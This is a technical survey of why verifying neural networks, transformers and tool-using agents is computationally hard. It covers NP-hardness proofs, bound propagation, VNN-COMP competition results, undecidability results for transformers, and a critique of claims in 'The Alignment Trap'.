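- An "or" of three items whose values add up to s becomes ReLU(s) − ReLU(s − 1). This is the function f from above. It gives 0 if all three items are false and 1 if at least one is true.
- An "and" of m clauses becomes ReLU(c₁ + … + cₘ − (m − 1)), where c₁ to cₘ are the outputs of the clauses. It gives 1 only if every clause gives 1.

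These gadgets give the correct outputs when the inputs are exactly 0 or 1, but the verifier can also use fractions. For example, the formula "(X or X or X) and (not X or not X or not X)" is false for either value of X. But at x = ½, the items in each clause add up to 1.5, so both clauses output 1 and the network wrongly evaluates the formula as true.

A further gadget, ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1), closes this loophole because it is zero at x = 0 and x = 1 and positive everywhere in between. (The version printed by Alsmann and colleagues returns ½ instead of 0 at x = 0, but the proof works with any gadget of this kind.) The specification then forbids an output if the "and" gadget gives 1 and all these extra gadgets give 0.

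The network can now produce a forbidden output exactly when the formula has a solution, and its size grows in proportion to the formula's. A verifier that was sound, complete and tractable for all ReLU networks would therefore solve 3-SAT, and hence every problem in NP, in polynomial time. That would mean P equals NP. Most computer scientists believe it does not, but nobody has settled the question.

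A counterexample is easy to check, because anyone can run the network on it. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, point out that deciding whether a network meets its specification on every input is *coNP-complete*, the counterpart of NP-complete for problems whose "no" answers have short certificates. Nobody knows of short certificates for every "yes" answer, which is the answer a developer needs to show that a network is safe.

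### Bounds and branches

Verifiers in use combine two techniques. *Bound propagation* computes, layer by layer, limits that the network's outputs cannot exceed. The crude calculation that gave −1 to 2 for f is its simplest form, interval bounds. Interval bounds are loose because they treat related quantities as independent. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, give an example without any ReLU. When x₁ and x₂ each lie between −1 and 1, the sum of x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ is 2x₁, which lies between −2 and 2, but interval bounds give −4 to 4. The looseness also compounds from layer to layer.

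A method called CROWN does better because it keeps the bounds as linear expressions in the original input. It encloses each undecided unit between two straight lines. If the unit's weighted sum z ranges from l (negative) to u (positive), then ReLU(z) is at most u(z − l)/(u − l) and at least λz, where λ is any slope from 0 to 1. For f, this gives

f(x) ≤ x/2 + 1 − λ(x − 1).

With λ = 0 the right-hand side reaches 2, and with λ = 1 it reaches 3, so neither choice proves the claim. With λ = ½ the x terms cancel and the bound is 1.5 everywhere, which is just low enough to prove it. A refinement, α-CROWN, searches for good slopes automatically. But no slope brings the bound for f below 1.5, so the method cannot prove that f never exceeds 1.4, although that is also true. It returns "unknown" instead, a limitation accepted in exchange for running in polynomial time.

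*Branch-and-bound* recovers completeness. When the bounds are too loose, the verifier picks an undecided unit, splits the problem into one part where the unit is on and one where it is off, and computes new bounds for each. To prove that f never exceeds 1.4, it could split on the second unit, which switches at x = 1. Where x is at most 1, that unit outputs zero, and even interval bounds show that f lies between 0 and 1. Where x is at least 1, both units are on and f is exactly 1. The proof therefore needs two parts instead of the three in the full case analysis. In a large network, branch-and-bound can avoid checking an enormous number of cases, because a bound that proves the property for one part proves it for every combination of the remaining units in that part.

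Branch-and-bound gives up tractability, because it examines an exponential number of parts if its bounds rarely settle any of them early. With a time limit, it also gives up completeness, since it must answer "unknown" when time runs out.

### Simplifying the network does not remove the hardness

The gadgets use exact real numbers and carefully chosen weights, so the problem might be hard only in this unrealistic setting. Three papers from 2026 test this by simplifying or perturbing the network.

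Developers often *quantise* a network, storing its weights with fewer bits so that it runs faster. Alsmann and colleagues prove that verifying quantised networks is still NP-complete. The gadgets need only a few simple numbers, plus enough bits to count the clauses, so even coarse arithmetic represents them exactly. This result corrects the impression from earlier work that quantisation makes the problem harder than NP. Alsmann and colleagues obtain a higher complexity, PSPACE-complete, only when the specification can refer to individual bits and the number of bits per weight is a separate part of the problem, written as an ordinary number. A few digits can then specify an enormous word length. No real chip has such word lengths, so the PSPACE result has little bearing on networks in use.

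Making the network narrow does not help either. Bournez and colleagues study networks in which no layer has more than four units, though there may be many layers. Verifying a single pass through such a network is NP-complete. They then feed the output back in as the next input, as happens roughly when a network controls a machine and each decision changes the situation it meets next. The question becomes whether some starting point leads to a forbidden state within T passes:

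- If the size of the problem counts T itself, the question is NP-complete.
- If the size counts only the digits of T, so that a million counts as seven, the question is NEXP-complete. Such problems provably have no polynomial-time solution, whether or not P equals NP.
- With no limit on the number of passes, the question is undecidable.

In the proof, the network simulates a Turing machine. It stores the machine's tape as the base-4 digits of a number, with each 0 on the tape written as the digit 1 and each 1 as the digit 3. The gap between the two digits lets a continuous function distinguish them. Most numbers between 0 and 1 do not encode a valid tape, so one of the network's four values tracks errors. It increases as soon as the simulation reads an invalid digit and never decreases afterwards.

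The undecidable case depends on unlimited precision. Each shift of the tape multiplies a number and any rounding error in it by four, and a 64-bit number holds only 32 base-4 digits. On a physical computer, whose memory is finite, the question is decidable. Bournez and colleagues suspect that the two harder results fail for networks that never magnify differences between inputs, but they have not proved it.

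A third approach might be to add random noise to the network's weights, since small random changes can make some hard problems easier. The best-known example is the simplex method for linear programming, which takes exponential time on specially built problems but becomes fast on average once they are changed slightly at random. In the single-author technical report *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, Soltanalian (2026) considers an adversary who chooses a network with weights between −1 and 1, after which random noise with a standard deviation of 2⁻¹¹ (about 0.0005) changes every weight. Soltanalian proves that no sound and complete verifier has polynomial expected running time for every network the adversary might choose, unless fast randomised algorithms exist for all of NP.

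The proof replaces 3-SAT with a version that leaves room for error. Even if either all of a formula's clauses can be true together or at most nine tenths of them can, it is NP-hard to tell which. Soltanalian translates a formula with m clauses into a network whose largest output is m/3 in the first case and at most 3m/10 in the second. A threshold halfway between these values leaves a margin of m/60 on each side. The total noise also grows with m, but at this noise level it grows more slowly than the margin, so the probability that it changes the right answer is at most e^(−m/8). Because the argument depends on the noise being small, it leaves open whether much larger noise would make verification easier, though such noise might also ruin the network.

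### What verifiers manage in practice

An annual competition, VNN-COMP, measures how verifiers perform on actual networks. Each question consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A verifier earns 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and nothing for "unknown", and it loses 150 points for a wrong answer. The time limits for a set of related questions normally cannot total more than six hours. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams entered the 2025 competition and one withdrew. The main and extended tracks together had 25 sets of questions. The winner was α,β-CROWN, which combines CROWN-style bounds with branch-and-bound on a graphics processor.

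It won again in 2026 against twelve other tools. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that it solved 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, or 93.8%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The time limits averaged about 141 seconds. The networks varied widely in size:

| Task | Parameters | Inputs that may vary | Time limit per question |
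|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classification | 4,000 | 30 | 20 seconds |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 116 seconds |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 100 seconds |
| Image classification, 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 seconds |
| Image classification, VGG-16 | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 20 minutes on average |

The collision-avoidance networks have 300 units each, the number used in the calculation above. In 2017, verifying one property of one such network took anywhere from seconds to days, and some runs never finished.

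The size of a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGG-16 has about 18 times as many parameters as the detector in SMIRK, the open braking system, but some of the questions about VGG-16 vary only a single pixel, which usually leaves few units undecided. The difficulty also depends on how the network is written. One set of questions comes from Relusplitter, a program that rewrites a network to have more undecided units while computing exactly the same function. This makes the same property harder to prove.

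SuperSimple, an entry that uses bound propagation without branching, proved 544 properties, about a quarter of the winner's total. It first searches for counterexamples and then computes CROWN and α-CROWN bounds. The comparison is somewhat unfair to SuperSimple, because the people who proposed some of the image questions had removed those that plain CROWN could settle.

Participants propose many of the questions and vote on which ones count in the main track. The proposers choose networks and time limits that give current tools a chance, so the 93.8% does not estimate how many networks in use can be verified. Many of the questions also concern tiny changes to a single image. For the vision transformers, each colour value may change by at most one step on the usual 256-step scale. Those transformers have only two or three layers and a simplified version of one standard component, and they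 classify about 60% of ordinary test images correctly.

The questions closest to SMIRK's task concern an object detector, and they show how far the tools are from handling a real camera's images. The proposers replaced the main part of a well-known detector with a much smaller network and shrank the image to 52 by 52 pixels, while SMIRK's camera delivers more than 130 times as many. The property to be proved is that at least one predicted box still shows the right object after a small change to the image. A proof for one photograph does not guarantee the property for any other.

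Verifiers can run out of time even on networks trained to be easy to verify. Konstantin Kaulen trained six image classifiers with a method that rewards tight bounds and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Of the 60,000 runs, 2,994 ended without an answer, including 14.3% of the runs on one network. That network classified 85.4% of the unchanged images correctly, but the verifier could prove the answer stable under small changes for only 60.3%. A narrower version classified 83.5% correctly, but it had fewer than half as many timeouts, and the verifier proved its answers stable for 66.0% of images.

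Verifiers are also programs and can contain bugs, so one set of questions in the competition consists of 100 networks built from 3-SAT formulas, with gadgets like those above. The proposer knows which formulas have solutions, so a wrong verdict exposes an error in the tool. Across the main track, the organisers recorded one wrong or unsupported answer from α,β-CROWN, 94 from NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and 955 from an early prototype with a known bug. Some conflicting results between tools come from rounding rather than bugs.

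### More processors

A verifier can run out of memory before it runs out of time. A graphics processor computing CROWN bounds must hold the network's weights and large tables of coefficients in memory at once. Vorobyov and Ilyushin spread this load over two processors by adapting two techniques used to train large models.

The first technique splits both the weights and the tables. It cut peak memory on a very wide network from 26.8 to 13.5 gigabytes, but inside the split parts the program fell back on interval bounds. On a network with six hidden layers, this moved the bounds by as much as 792, leaving them sound but so loose that they prove very little. The second technique splits only the weights and reassembles each layer when the calculation reaches it. It gave exactly the same bounds as a single processor and reduced peak memory by 34% to 39% on wide networks.

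Vorobyov and Ilyushin tried only the second technique with branch-and-bound, and it saved little or no memory. Most of the memory in branch-and-bound goes to the adjustable slopes, and the program keeps a separate set of slopes for every part of the problem it is working on. One small network had 1.5 megabytes of weights and about 1.5 gigabytes of slopes, so splitting the weights saved nothing. They name splitting the slopes as the next step.

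More hardware helps only a little when the work grows exponentially. In the worst case, each additional undecided unit doubles the work, so doubling the number of processors lets a verifier handle one more unit in the same time, and a thousand times as many processors let it handle about ten more.

### The "Alignment Trap"

In *The Alignment Trap*, Yao (2025) draws much larger conclusions from this kind of hardness. Yao argues that as AI systems become more capable, they can do more damage, so society demands error rates closer to zero, while verifying them becomes intractable and safe systems become vanishingly rare. Yao concludes that developers must limit capability, accept risks that nobody can verify, or find a form of safety that does not rely on verification. The paper has a single author, and according to its abstract, a computer-checked version of the main proofs was still in progress.

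Yao first claims that verification is coNP-complete for systems above some threshold of expressiveness. For ReLU networks as a class, this agrees with the results above. Yao then infers that every verification algorithm takes exponential time on some systems, which does not follow. Even if P differs from NP, coNP-completeness rules out only polynomial-time algorithms. Some growth rates lie between polynomial and exponential, so proving an exponential lower bound requires a stronger assumption.

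The claim also applies to a class of systems as a whole, not to each system in it. A more expressive class contains more systems that are hard to verify, but it still contains all the easy ones. For example, a controller that always brakes belongs to even the most expressive class and is trivial to verify.

Yao says that checking a network remains hard even when people tolerate a small error rate, such as less than one in a million, and could take longer than the age of the universe. If the error rate means the share of failures among situations drawn from some source, engineers can estimate it by sampling. About three million independent trials without a failure support a rate below one in a million with 95% confidence, however large the network is. This is weaker than a proof, but it avoids the running time Yao describes.

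Yao claims that the safe settings of a network's weights have "measure zero". If each possible setting is a point in a space, this means that the safe ones take up no volume, like a line in a room. For specifications of the kind verifiers check, the claim is false whenever some network meets the specification by a margin. The function f has a maximum of 1, and its specification allows 1.5. Changing every weight and constant in f by up to 0.01 changes the output by at most about 0.1, so the resulting networks also meet the specification, and together they fill a small box with positive volume. The same holds for any ReLU network that meets its specification by a margin on a bounded input domain, because its output changes continuously with its weights.

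Soltanalian's proof relies on this fact. In the proof, safe networks almost always stay safe after noise changes every weight. If safe settings had measure zero, continuous noise would make every safe network unsafe with probability 1. Yao's claim can hold only if safety requires something exact, such as matching one particular function on every input, and few engineering requirements are that strict.

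Yao also claims that safe policies make up at most a 2^(−2^m) share of all policies. If m is the number of input bits and a policy answers yes or no to each input, there are 2^(2^m) possible policies. This share is then a single policy, so the claim assumes that exactly one answer is acceptable for every input. If there are more possible answers, the share corresponds to half of them being acceptable for each input. In either case, a function can be rare among all possible functions without being hard to find. The function that adds two numbers is just as rare, yet programmers write it without searching through the others, and training does not pick networks at random either.

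The remaining limit is worst-case hardness, meaning that if P differs from NP, every fast verifier fails on some network. This does not show that trained networks are hard to verify, because the networks in the proofs are built to encode logic formulas. Soltanalian says that the theorem about noise does not imply that typical trained networks are hard, and Bournez and colleagues say that their analysis does not by itself explain how verifiers behave on trained networks. Competition results are better evidence about trained networks. Verifiers settle many questions about networks with millions of parameters within minutes but fail on some much smaller ones, and no theorem predicts which networks will be easy.

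Worst cases matter more when somebody tries to make a network hard to verify. Relusplitter does this without changing what the network computes. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, a network can also contain behaviours that no efficient inspection will find.

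## Whether these limits apply to language models and agents

A language model reads a text and predicts the next *token*, which is a word or part of a word. Software adds the chosen token to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the answer is complete. Nearly all current language models are *transformers*, networks that combine ordinary layers of units with *attention*, an operation that lets each position in the text draw on information from other positions.

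Unlike the networks in the previous section, language models take input of varying length and read their own output. Either difference can make questions about them undecidable, but only if some quantity, such as the length of the input or output, can grow without limit.

### What has to grow

A system is *Turing-complete* if it can perform any computation a Turing machine can. A Turing machine has an unlimited tape, so a transformer can be Turing-complete only if its numerical precision, its input or its intermediate steps can also grow without limit.

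*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) notes that early proofs assumed infinitely precise numbers. One such number can hold an entire tape in its digits, as in the narrow networks of the previous section. Later proofs use *working steps*, the intermediate text (or "chain of thought") that a model writes before its answer. The transformer writes a token for each step of the Turing machine, recording the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. It then uses attention to look up earlier tokens and determine what is on the tape.

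Brösamle and Eckstein (2026), in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, study transformers that are closer to the models in use. These transformers round their numbers and use *softmax* attention, which spreads its weight over all positions according to their scores. Many proofs use *hardmax*, which gives weight only to the positions with the highest score. The transformer's depth and width need to grow only with the logarithm of the number of steps it simulates. Brösamle and Eckstein calculate that a common 16-bit number format would be precise enough for texts of up to about 10³⁸ tokens.

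Even so, each of these networks handles computations only up to a chosen length. In all six constructions that Brösamle and Eckstein compare, the network's size or precision grows with the time or memory the computation uses. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) keeps the size of a softmax network fixed, but the network's precision grows in proportion to the number of steps, and the number of tokens grows exponentially.

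A deployed model has fixed weights, a fixed number format and a fixed *context window*, the longest text it can read at once. Schuurmans (2023), in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, points out that a deterministic model of this kind is equivalent to a *finite automaton*, a machine with finitely many states. Its state is the contents of the context window. If the software always picks the most probable token and drops the oldest one when the window is full, the same window contents eventually recur, and the model repeats itself from then on. Whether the model will ever print a given word after a given prompt is therefore decidable.

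Most services pick tokens at random according to their probabilities. Softmax gives every token a probability above zero, at least before rounding, so if the software may pick any token, the model could print almost any sentence. A guarantee that it will never print a particular sentence would then almost always be false. The guarantee has to limit the sentence's probability instead, or restrict which tokens the software may pick.

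### From undecidable to intractable

In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) ask whether a given transformer accepts any text at all. "Accepts" can mean any output of interest, such as a spam filter letting a message through, so a verifier has to answer this question to check even simple rules. Their transformers are *encoders*, which read a whole text and return one verdict without writing intermediate steps.

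The most general version of the question is undecidable. The proof uses a tiling puzzle with rules for which tiles may lie side by side and which may follow one another from row to row. The first row has one tile, and each later row has one more than the row before it. The puzzle is to find a finite arrangement that starts with one given tile and ends with another. No algorithm can tell for every set of tiles whether such an arrangement exists, because the rows can record the successive contents of a Turing machine's tape.

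For any set of tiles, Sälzer and colleagues build an encoder that reads an arrangement written out row by row. The encoder works out each tile's row and column from its position in the text, uses attention to look up the neighbouring tiles, and accepts if the arrangement obeys every rule. It accepts or rejects every text, and checking any one arrangement is easy. But no algorithm can decide, for every set of tiles, whether an acceptable arrangement of any length exists.

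The answer depends on how much of the model is fixed. The first six rows of this table come from Sälzer and colleagues, and the last comes from *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025).

| Transformer | Length of text | Does it accept any text? |
|---|---|---|
| Hardmax encoders with exact numbers | Unlimited | Undecidable |
| The same, with precision growing as the logarithm of the text's length | Unlimited | Undecidable |
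| Any computable class that includes the first row | At most n, where n itself counts towards the problem's size | NP-complete |
| The same | At most n, where only the digits of n count | NEXPTIME-complete |
| Encoders with fixed-width numbers and position codes that repeat | Unlimited | Decidable, in NEXPTIME |
| Encoders with fixed-width numbers and any position codes | Unlimited | Decidable, NEXPTIME-hard |
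| Unique-hard-attention transformers with masking | Unlimited | EXPSPACE-complete |

NEXPTIME is another name for NEXP, the class from the previous section whose hardest problems provably have no polynomial-time solution. EXPSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory exponential in the problem's size.

The third and fourth rows describe the same question and differ only in how the limit n is written. In both, the certificate for a "yes" is an accepted text, which anyone can check by running the transformer on it. This text is no longer than the problem's description if n counts in full toward the description's length, but it can be exponentially longer if only the digits of n count.

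In the fifth and sixth rows, fixed-width numbers make the question decidable even though the text may have any length. An encoder with a fixed number of bits can distinguish only a limited number of situations, so some stretch of any sufficiently long accepted text can be removed without changing the verdict. If the encoder accepts any text at all, it accepts one of at most exponential length, and a verifier can stop searching at that length.

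The third row is the most relevant to a deployed model with a fixed context window, since developers can easily run the model on a full window. The hardness proofs use hardmax, and Sälzer and colleagues left open whether softmax gives the same results. Bergsträßer and colleagues report that Sälzer and others have since proved the problem undecidable for softmax when precision is finite but has no upper limit.

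A short argument shows that deciding whether a softmax transformer accepts some prompt of limited length is also NP-hard. Each token of the prompt gives the truth value of one variable in a 3-SAT formula. With equal scores, softmax attention averages over the whole prompt, which brings every truth value to the last position. ReLU layers can then evaluate the formula with the gadgets from the previous section, so the transformer accepts some prompt exactly when the formula has a solution.

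### How a small transformer can describe a huge automaton

The last row of the table covers transformers in which each position copies information from exactly one other position, the one with the highest score. If several positions tie, it copies from either the leftmost or the rightmost of them. *Masking* can restrict each position to those before it, as it does in language models that generate text.

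Bergsträßer and colleagues start with a transformer that accepts a text only if its blocks are numbered consecutively in binary. With four binary digits, the text has 16 blocks, numbered from 0000 to 1111, and each block also contains a letter. At the end of each block, the transformer attends to the end of the previous block and checks that the number has gone up by one. The transformer's size grows only polynomially with the number of digits, N, but the shortest text it accepts has 2ᴺ blocks.

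They then restart the count each time it finishes, so that each full count forms one row of a grid and the block numbers serve as column numbers. The transformer can find the same column in the previous row by attending to the most recent block with the same number. It can therefore check a complete record of a Turing machine's run on an exponentially long tape, just as the encoder above checked tiles.

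Bergsträßer and colleagues choose a machine that writes 2ⁿ zeros on its tape and counts up in binary until every digit is 1. This takes at least 2^(2ⁿ) steps, so the shortest text that the transformer accepts is at least that long. For n = 10, this lower bound has 309 digits.

A finite automaton that accepts at least one text must accept one no longer than its number of states, because a longer text would take it through some state twice, and the part between the two visits could be removed. An automaton equivalent to this transformer therefore needs at least 2^(2ⁿ) states, although the transformer's size is only polynomial in n. Bergsträßer and colleagues call this property *succinctness*. Because of it, a verifier cannot, in general, check a transformer by translating it into an automaton, as the automaton may be too large to write down.

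EXPSPACE-completeness also rules out fast methods that avoid automata, since every method that is always right needs exponential memory on some transformers. The same holds for deciding whether two of these transformers accept the same texts, which a developer might want to know after compressing a model. The complexity of the first question drops to NEXPTIME if each position can look only backwards and attention always takes the earliest match instead of the most recent one.

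This result concerns claims about texts of every length, but no context window can hold a text of 10³⁰⁸ tokens. Bergsträßer and colleagues also leave the succinctness of softmax transformers to future work.

### Why finite does not mean checkable

A context window makes the number of possible prompts finite, but still far too large to test exhaustively. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000²⁰, or 10¹⁰⁰, prompts of exactly 20 tokens. A computer that tested a billion per second would take about 3 × 10⁸³ years to finish.

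Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) note in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* that, in the worst case, a verifier with only black-box access needs about as many queries as there are inputs. A verifier with access to the weights may be able to rule out many prompts at once, as bound propagation does for images, but because of the NP-hardness described above, no known method does this quickly for every transformer.

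### Agents with files and tools

An *agent* is a language model that runs in a loop and can use tools, for example to write files, execute code or search the web. It can store its state outside the model, in files that can hold far more than the context window, so the argument that the model is a finite automaton does not cover the whole system.

Schuurmans built a simple system from Flan-U-PaLM 540B, a Google language model, and an external memory. A short program takes a prompt from the memory, passes it to the model, carries out any instructions in the reply, such as "store 1 here", and fetches the next prompt. Schuurmans wrote prompts that make this loop imitate a *universal* Turing machine, which can simulate every other Turing machine. The machine has only 15 states and two symbols, so the model receives only 29 different prompts, apart from the contents of the memory. Schuurmans tested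 all 29 with random sampling switched off, and the model answered every one correctly.

The tests cover every prompt the program sends to the model, so they prove that the model does its part correctly. But questions about the combined system remain undecidable, because no algorithm can determine, for every initial state of the memory, whether the loop will stop.

The demonstration needed careful prompts. Some other models failed, and Schuurmans could not get reliable answers to instructions of the form "if … then … else". The demonstration shows that a language model with memory can act as a universal computer, but it does not show that ordinary agents do.

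Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024), in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, later removed the separate program and used the text itself as memory. The model reads a window at the front of a long text and adds its output to the back, and the window moves forward by one token. With a single prompt, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly applied all 2,027 rules of a universal machine.

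How much the model may write at each step turns out to be crucial:

- **One token per step:** The unread text never gets longer, so the memory is limited by the original input. It is decidable whether the system halts on a given input.
- **Up to two tokens per step:** The unread text can grow, and the system can simulate any Turing machine. Halting is then undecidable.

Ordinary chat services don't queue text in this way, but agents that write files can do without the queue. If an agent executes code, the model doesn't even have to do the simulating. If the agent runs any script it finds in a folder, predicting whether it will ever delete a certain file requires predicting whether an arbitrary script will delete it.

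The undecidability results generally apply again when the agent's memory and running time have no limit and the guarantee must cover every task and file that people might give it. They do not apply if the agent can run only a fixed list of programs whose behaviour people already understand.

A limit on an agent's total running time makes such questions decidable, as it does for programs in general. However, a checker that is always correct cannot be much faster than the agent in every case. It also has to consider everything that web pages and other tools might return within the limit.

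A limit on an agent's computation has to cover its tools as well as its model. An agent that stops after 100 calls to its model may already have started a background process or scheduled a job for next week, so counting calls is not enough to determine what its programs will do later.

### Limits on the model itself

Merrill and Sabharwal prove a different kind of limit, on what a transformer can compute. If a transformer's precision grows with the logarithm of the text's length, then in one pass, which produces one token, it can compute only functions in the class TC⁰. These are the functions that circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can compute with *threshold gates*, which output 1 if at least, or at most, a certain number of their inputs are 1.

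Because its depth is fixed, the transformer can do many operations in parallel but only a limited number in sequence, however long the text is. Most computer scientists believe that some problems solvable in polynomial time lie outside TC⁰. If so, no such transformer can decide in one pass, for every grammar and every string, whether the grammar generates the string.

The result applies only to sufficiently long inputs, so a large transformer may still get every short case right. It also doesn't cover models that read their own output. Each token a model writes gives it another pass through the network, so a model that writes t intermediate tokens can carry out about t steps in sequence. The constructions of Brösamle and Eckstein use these repeated passes to extend transformers from TC⁰ to simulating Turing machines.

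They also trained small transformers to solve Sudokus by systematic search. Those that wrote all their working as one continuous text failed once the text passed a certain length. Transformers of the same size that regularly replaced their working with a short summary reliably solved very hard puzzles. Making the networks in the first group larger helped with long texts, but using 32-bit instead of 16-bit numbers made almost no difference.

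A model with little computational power can still be hard to verify. The encoders of Sälzer and colleagues check a tiling by comparing each tile with its neighbours, a shallow, parallel task that they do in four layers with logarithmic precision. Yet no algorithm can decide, for every such encoder, whether it accepts at least one text.

Working steps make a small network harder to check even when its running time is limited. Brösamle and Eckstein show that a network can simulate t steps with weights and other dimensions that grow only as powers of log t. In the worst case, the time an always-correct checker needs grows roughly with t, far faster than the size of the network.

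### Verifying language models through automata

Researchers have long had tools for proving how automata and simple programs behave on inputs of every length. Two projects from 2026 try to apply these tools to transformers.

*Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)* (Jiang, Hague and colleagues, 2026) uses C-RASP, a small programming language that imitates what transformers can compute by counting. One C-RASP program checks whether brackets match by counting the opening and closing ones. It accepts a text if the closing count never exceeds the opening count along the way and the two are equal at the end. C-RASP can also tell whether a text has more a's than b's, but not whether the number of a's is even, which transformers also struggle to learn.

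Jiang, Hague and colleagues translate these programs into Lustre, a language for embedded control software, and pass them to an existing verifier. The verifier can prove, for example, that two programs accept the same texts, whatever their length. Learning a program from examples and verifying it took at most 300 seconds in total for each test problem. The general problem is undecidable, so the verifier must fail on some programs.

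These proofs cover C-RASP programs, and nobody has a way to turn an ordinary trained transformer into one. Existing translations start from idealised transformers. Some researchers conjecture that C-RASP captures everything transformers can learn from short texts and carry over to longer ones, but even a proof of this would not provide the program for a particular model.

Agarwal and colleagues want to approximate the transformer itself with a *weighted automaton*, which attaches a number to each transition between states. To score a text, the automaton multiplies the numbers along each path that matches the text and adds the products.

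The method first rewrites a transformer with one attention layer as a recurrent network, which reads a text token by token and keeps running totals. It then splits texts into a beginning and an end, and fills a table with the network's output for every combination up to some length. If a few patterns explain most of the table, a standard algebraic method turns them into an automaton with few states.

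The first step has a gap because the recurrent network has to weight each earlier token by its relevance to the last token before it has read the last token. Keeping separate totals for every possible last token would fix this in a one-layer transformer, but it would require 100,000 times the memory for a vocabulary of 100,000. This fix fails in deeper transformers because the weights depend on the whole text. However, the second step doesn't need the first, because anyone can fill the table by running the transformer directly.

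The size of the table is the larger obstacle. It grows exponentially with the length of the pieces, and with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and pieces of at most two tokens, it has about 10²⁰ entries. Agarwal and colleagues call this growth a fundamental bottleneck and have not run the method on a real transformer.

They also propose a statistical test of whether a language model's outputs follow nearly the same distribution as a known automaton. The test should accept if the distance between the two distributions is below ε and reject if it is above. No finite number of samples can guarantee this, because a model just below the threshold is almost indistinguishable from one just above it. A workable test needs separate thresholds for accepting and rejecting, with a gap between them. Even then, the number of samples in their formula grows almost in proportion to the number of possible texts,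 and there are already about 10¹⁵ possible texts of up to three tokens.

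## Accurate networks that exist but cannot be computed

The limits so far concern checking an existing system, but building one is also limited. For some problems, an accurate neural network exists mathematically, but no algorithm can find its weights from the data. More computing power doesn't help, because the algorithm receives only approximations of real numbers, which may never give it the information it needs.

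### Algorithms that read real numbers

A number such as √2 has infinitely many digits, so no computer can read it whole. In the usual theory of computing with real numbers, an algorithm instead reads approximations, the nth of which is off by at most 2⁻ⁿ. It can read as many as it needs, but it must produce an answer after finitely many.

Under these rules, no algorithm can decide whether a number is exactly zero. Suppose an algorithm receives the approximations 0, 0, 0 and so on, and answers "zero" after 20 of them. The same 20 approximations are accurate enough for 2⁻²¹, so the algorithm would wrongly answer "zero" for that number too. For the same reason, every function that an algorithm can compute in this sense is continuous.

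In many practical problems, a tiny change in the input can make the answer jump. *On the consistent reasoning paradox of intelligence and optimal trust in AI* (Bastounis, Campodonico et al., 2024) gives the example of a patient who receives two treatments, with dosage rates a₁ and a₂ per second. The durations x₁ and x₂ must minimize the total time x₁ + x₂ while delivering a total dose a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ of 1. The best plan uses only the treatment with the higher rate. If the rates are equal, every split is equally good.

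Suppose both rates are very close to 1. If the first is slightly faster, the only right plan is about (1, 0), and if the second is slightly faster, the only right plan is about (0, 1). An algorithm that keeps reading "1" for both rates must eventually output a plan, and what it has read by then fits either case. The two plans are about 1.4 apart, so any plan it outputs is off by at least about 0.7 in one of the two cases. Choosing between the two plans by coin toss gives an even chance of being right.

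When the rates are nearly equal, every split takes nearly the same total time, so the patient would hardly notice a "wrong" plan. The algorithm fails to find the exact optimum, but this matters only if someone needs it.

### K digits, K − 1 digits and K − 2 digits

In medical imaging, the particular answer does matter, because it is the image. An MRI scanner takes m measurements, y, of an image x with N unknown values, where m is smaller than N. The measurements are y = Ax + e, where the matrix A describes the scanner and e is noise. Many images fit the same measurements, so standard methods pick one that fits well and has a small sum of absolute values, much as the treatment plan has a small total time.

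Colbrook, Antun and Hansen (2022), in *The difficulty of computing stable and accurate neural networks*, ask whether a training algorithm can produce a network that solves such problems. For any finite list of measurements, there is a network that returns an exact solution for each, because a ReLU network can match any finite list of inputs and outputs. But the training algorithm receives only approximations of A and y, and approximate solutions to the approximated problems.

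Let "correct to K digits" mean an error of at most 10⁻ᴷ. For every whole number K above 2 and every L, Colbrook and colleagues prove that there is an infinite class of these problems with three properties:

- **K digits:** No algorithm can produce a network this accurate for every problem in the class. A randomised algorithm cannot guarantee a success rate above one half either.
- **K − 1 digits:** An algorithm can do it, but no fixed amount of data is enough for the whole class.
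- **K − 2 digits:** An algorithm can do it with only L items of data.

"Data" here includes finer and finer approximations of the same examples, so needing more data does not necessarily mean needing more scans. The problems are also *well-conditioned*, which normally indicates that small errors in the data do little harm.

The theorem relies on pairs of problems whose data are almost identical but whose solutions are far apart. A smaller version of the treatment problem shows the same pattern for K = 3. If the total dose is 0.01 instead of 1, the two candidate plans are about (0.01, 0) and (0, 0.01). An even split is off by at most about 0.007, and no algorithm can guarantee a smaller error. An algorithm can therefore guarantee two digits of accuracy but not three.

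Adding problems with a dose of 0.1 gives the other two levels. In these problems the rates are never exactly equal, but they may differ by arbitrarily little. An even split is then off by about 0.07, which is accurate enough for one digit and needs only coarse data. For two digits, the algorithm has to keep reading approximations until they show which rate is higher. This always happens eventually, but no fixed number of approximations is enough for every case.

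Missing information is a different obstacle from the halting problem. Colbrook and colleagues point out that their theorem would hold even for a machine that could solve the halting problem.

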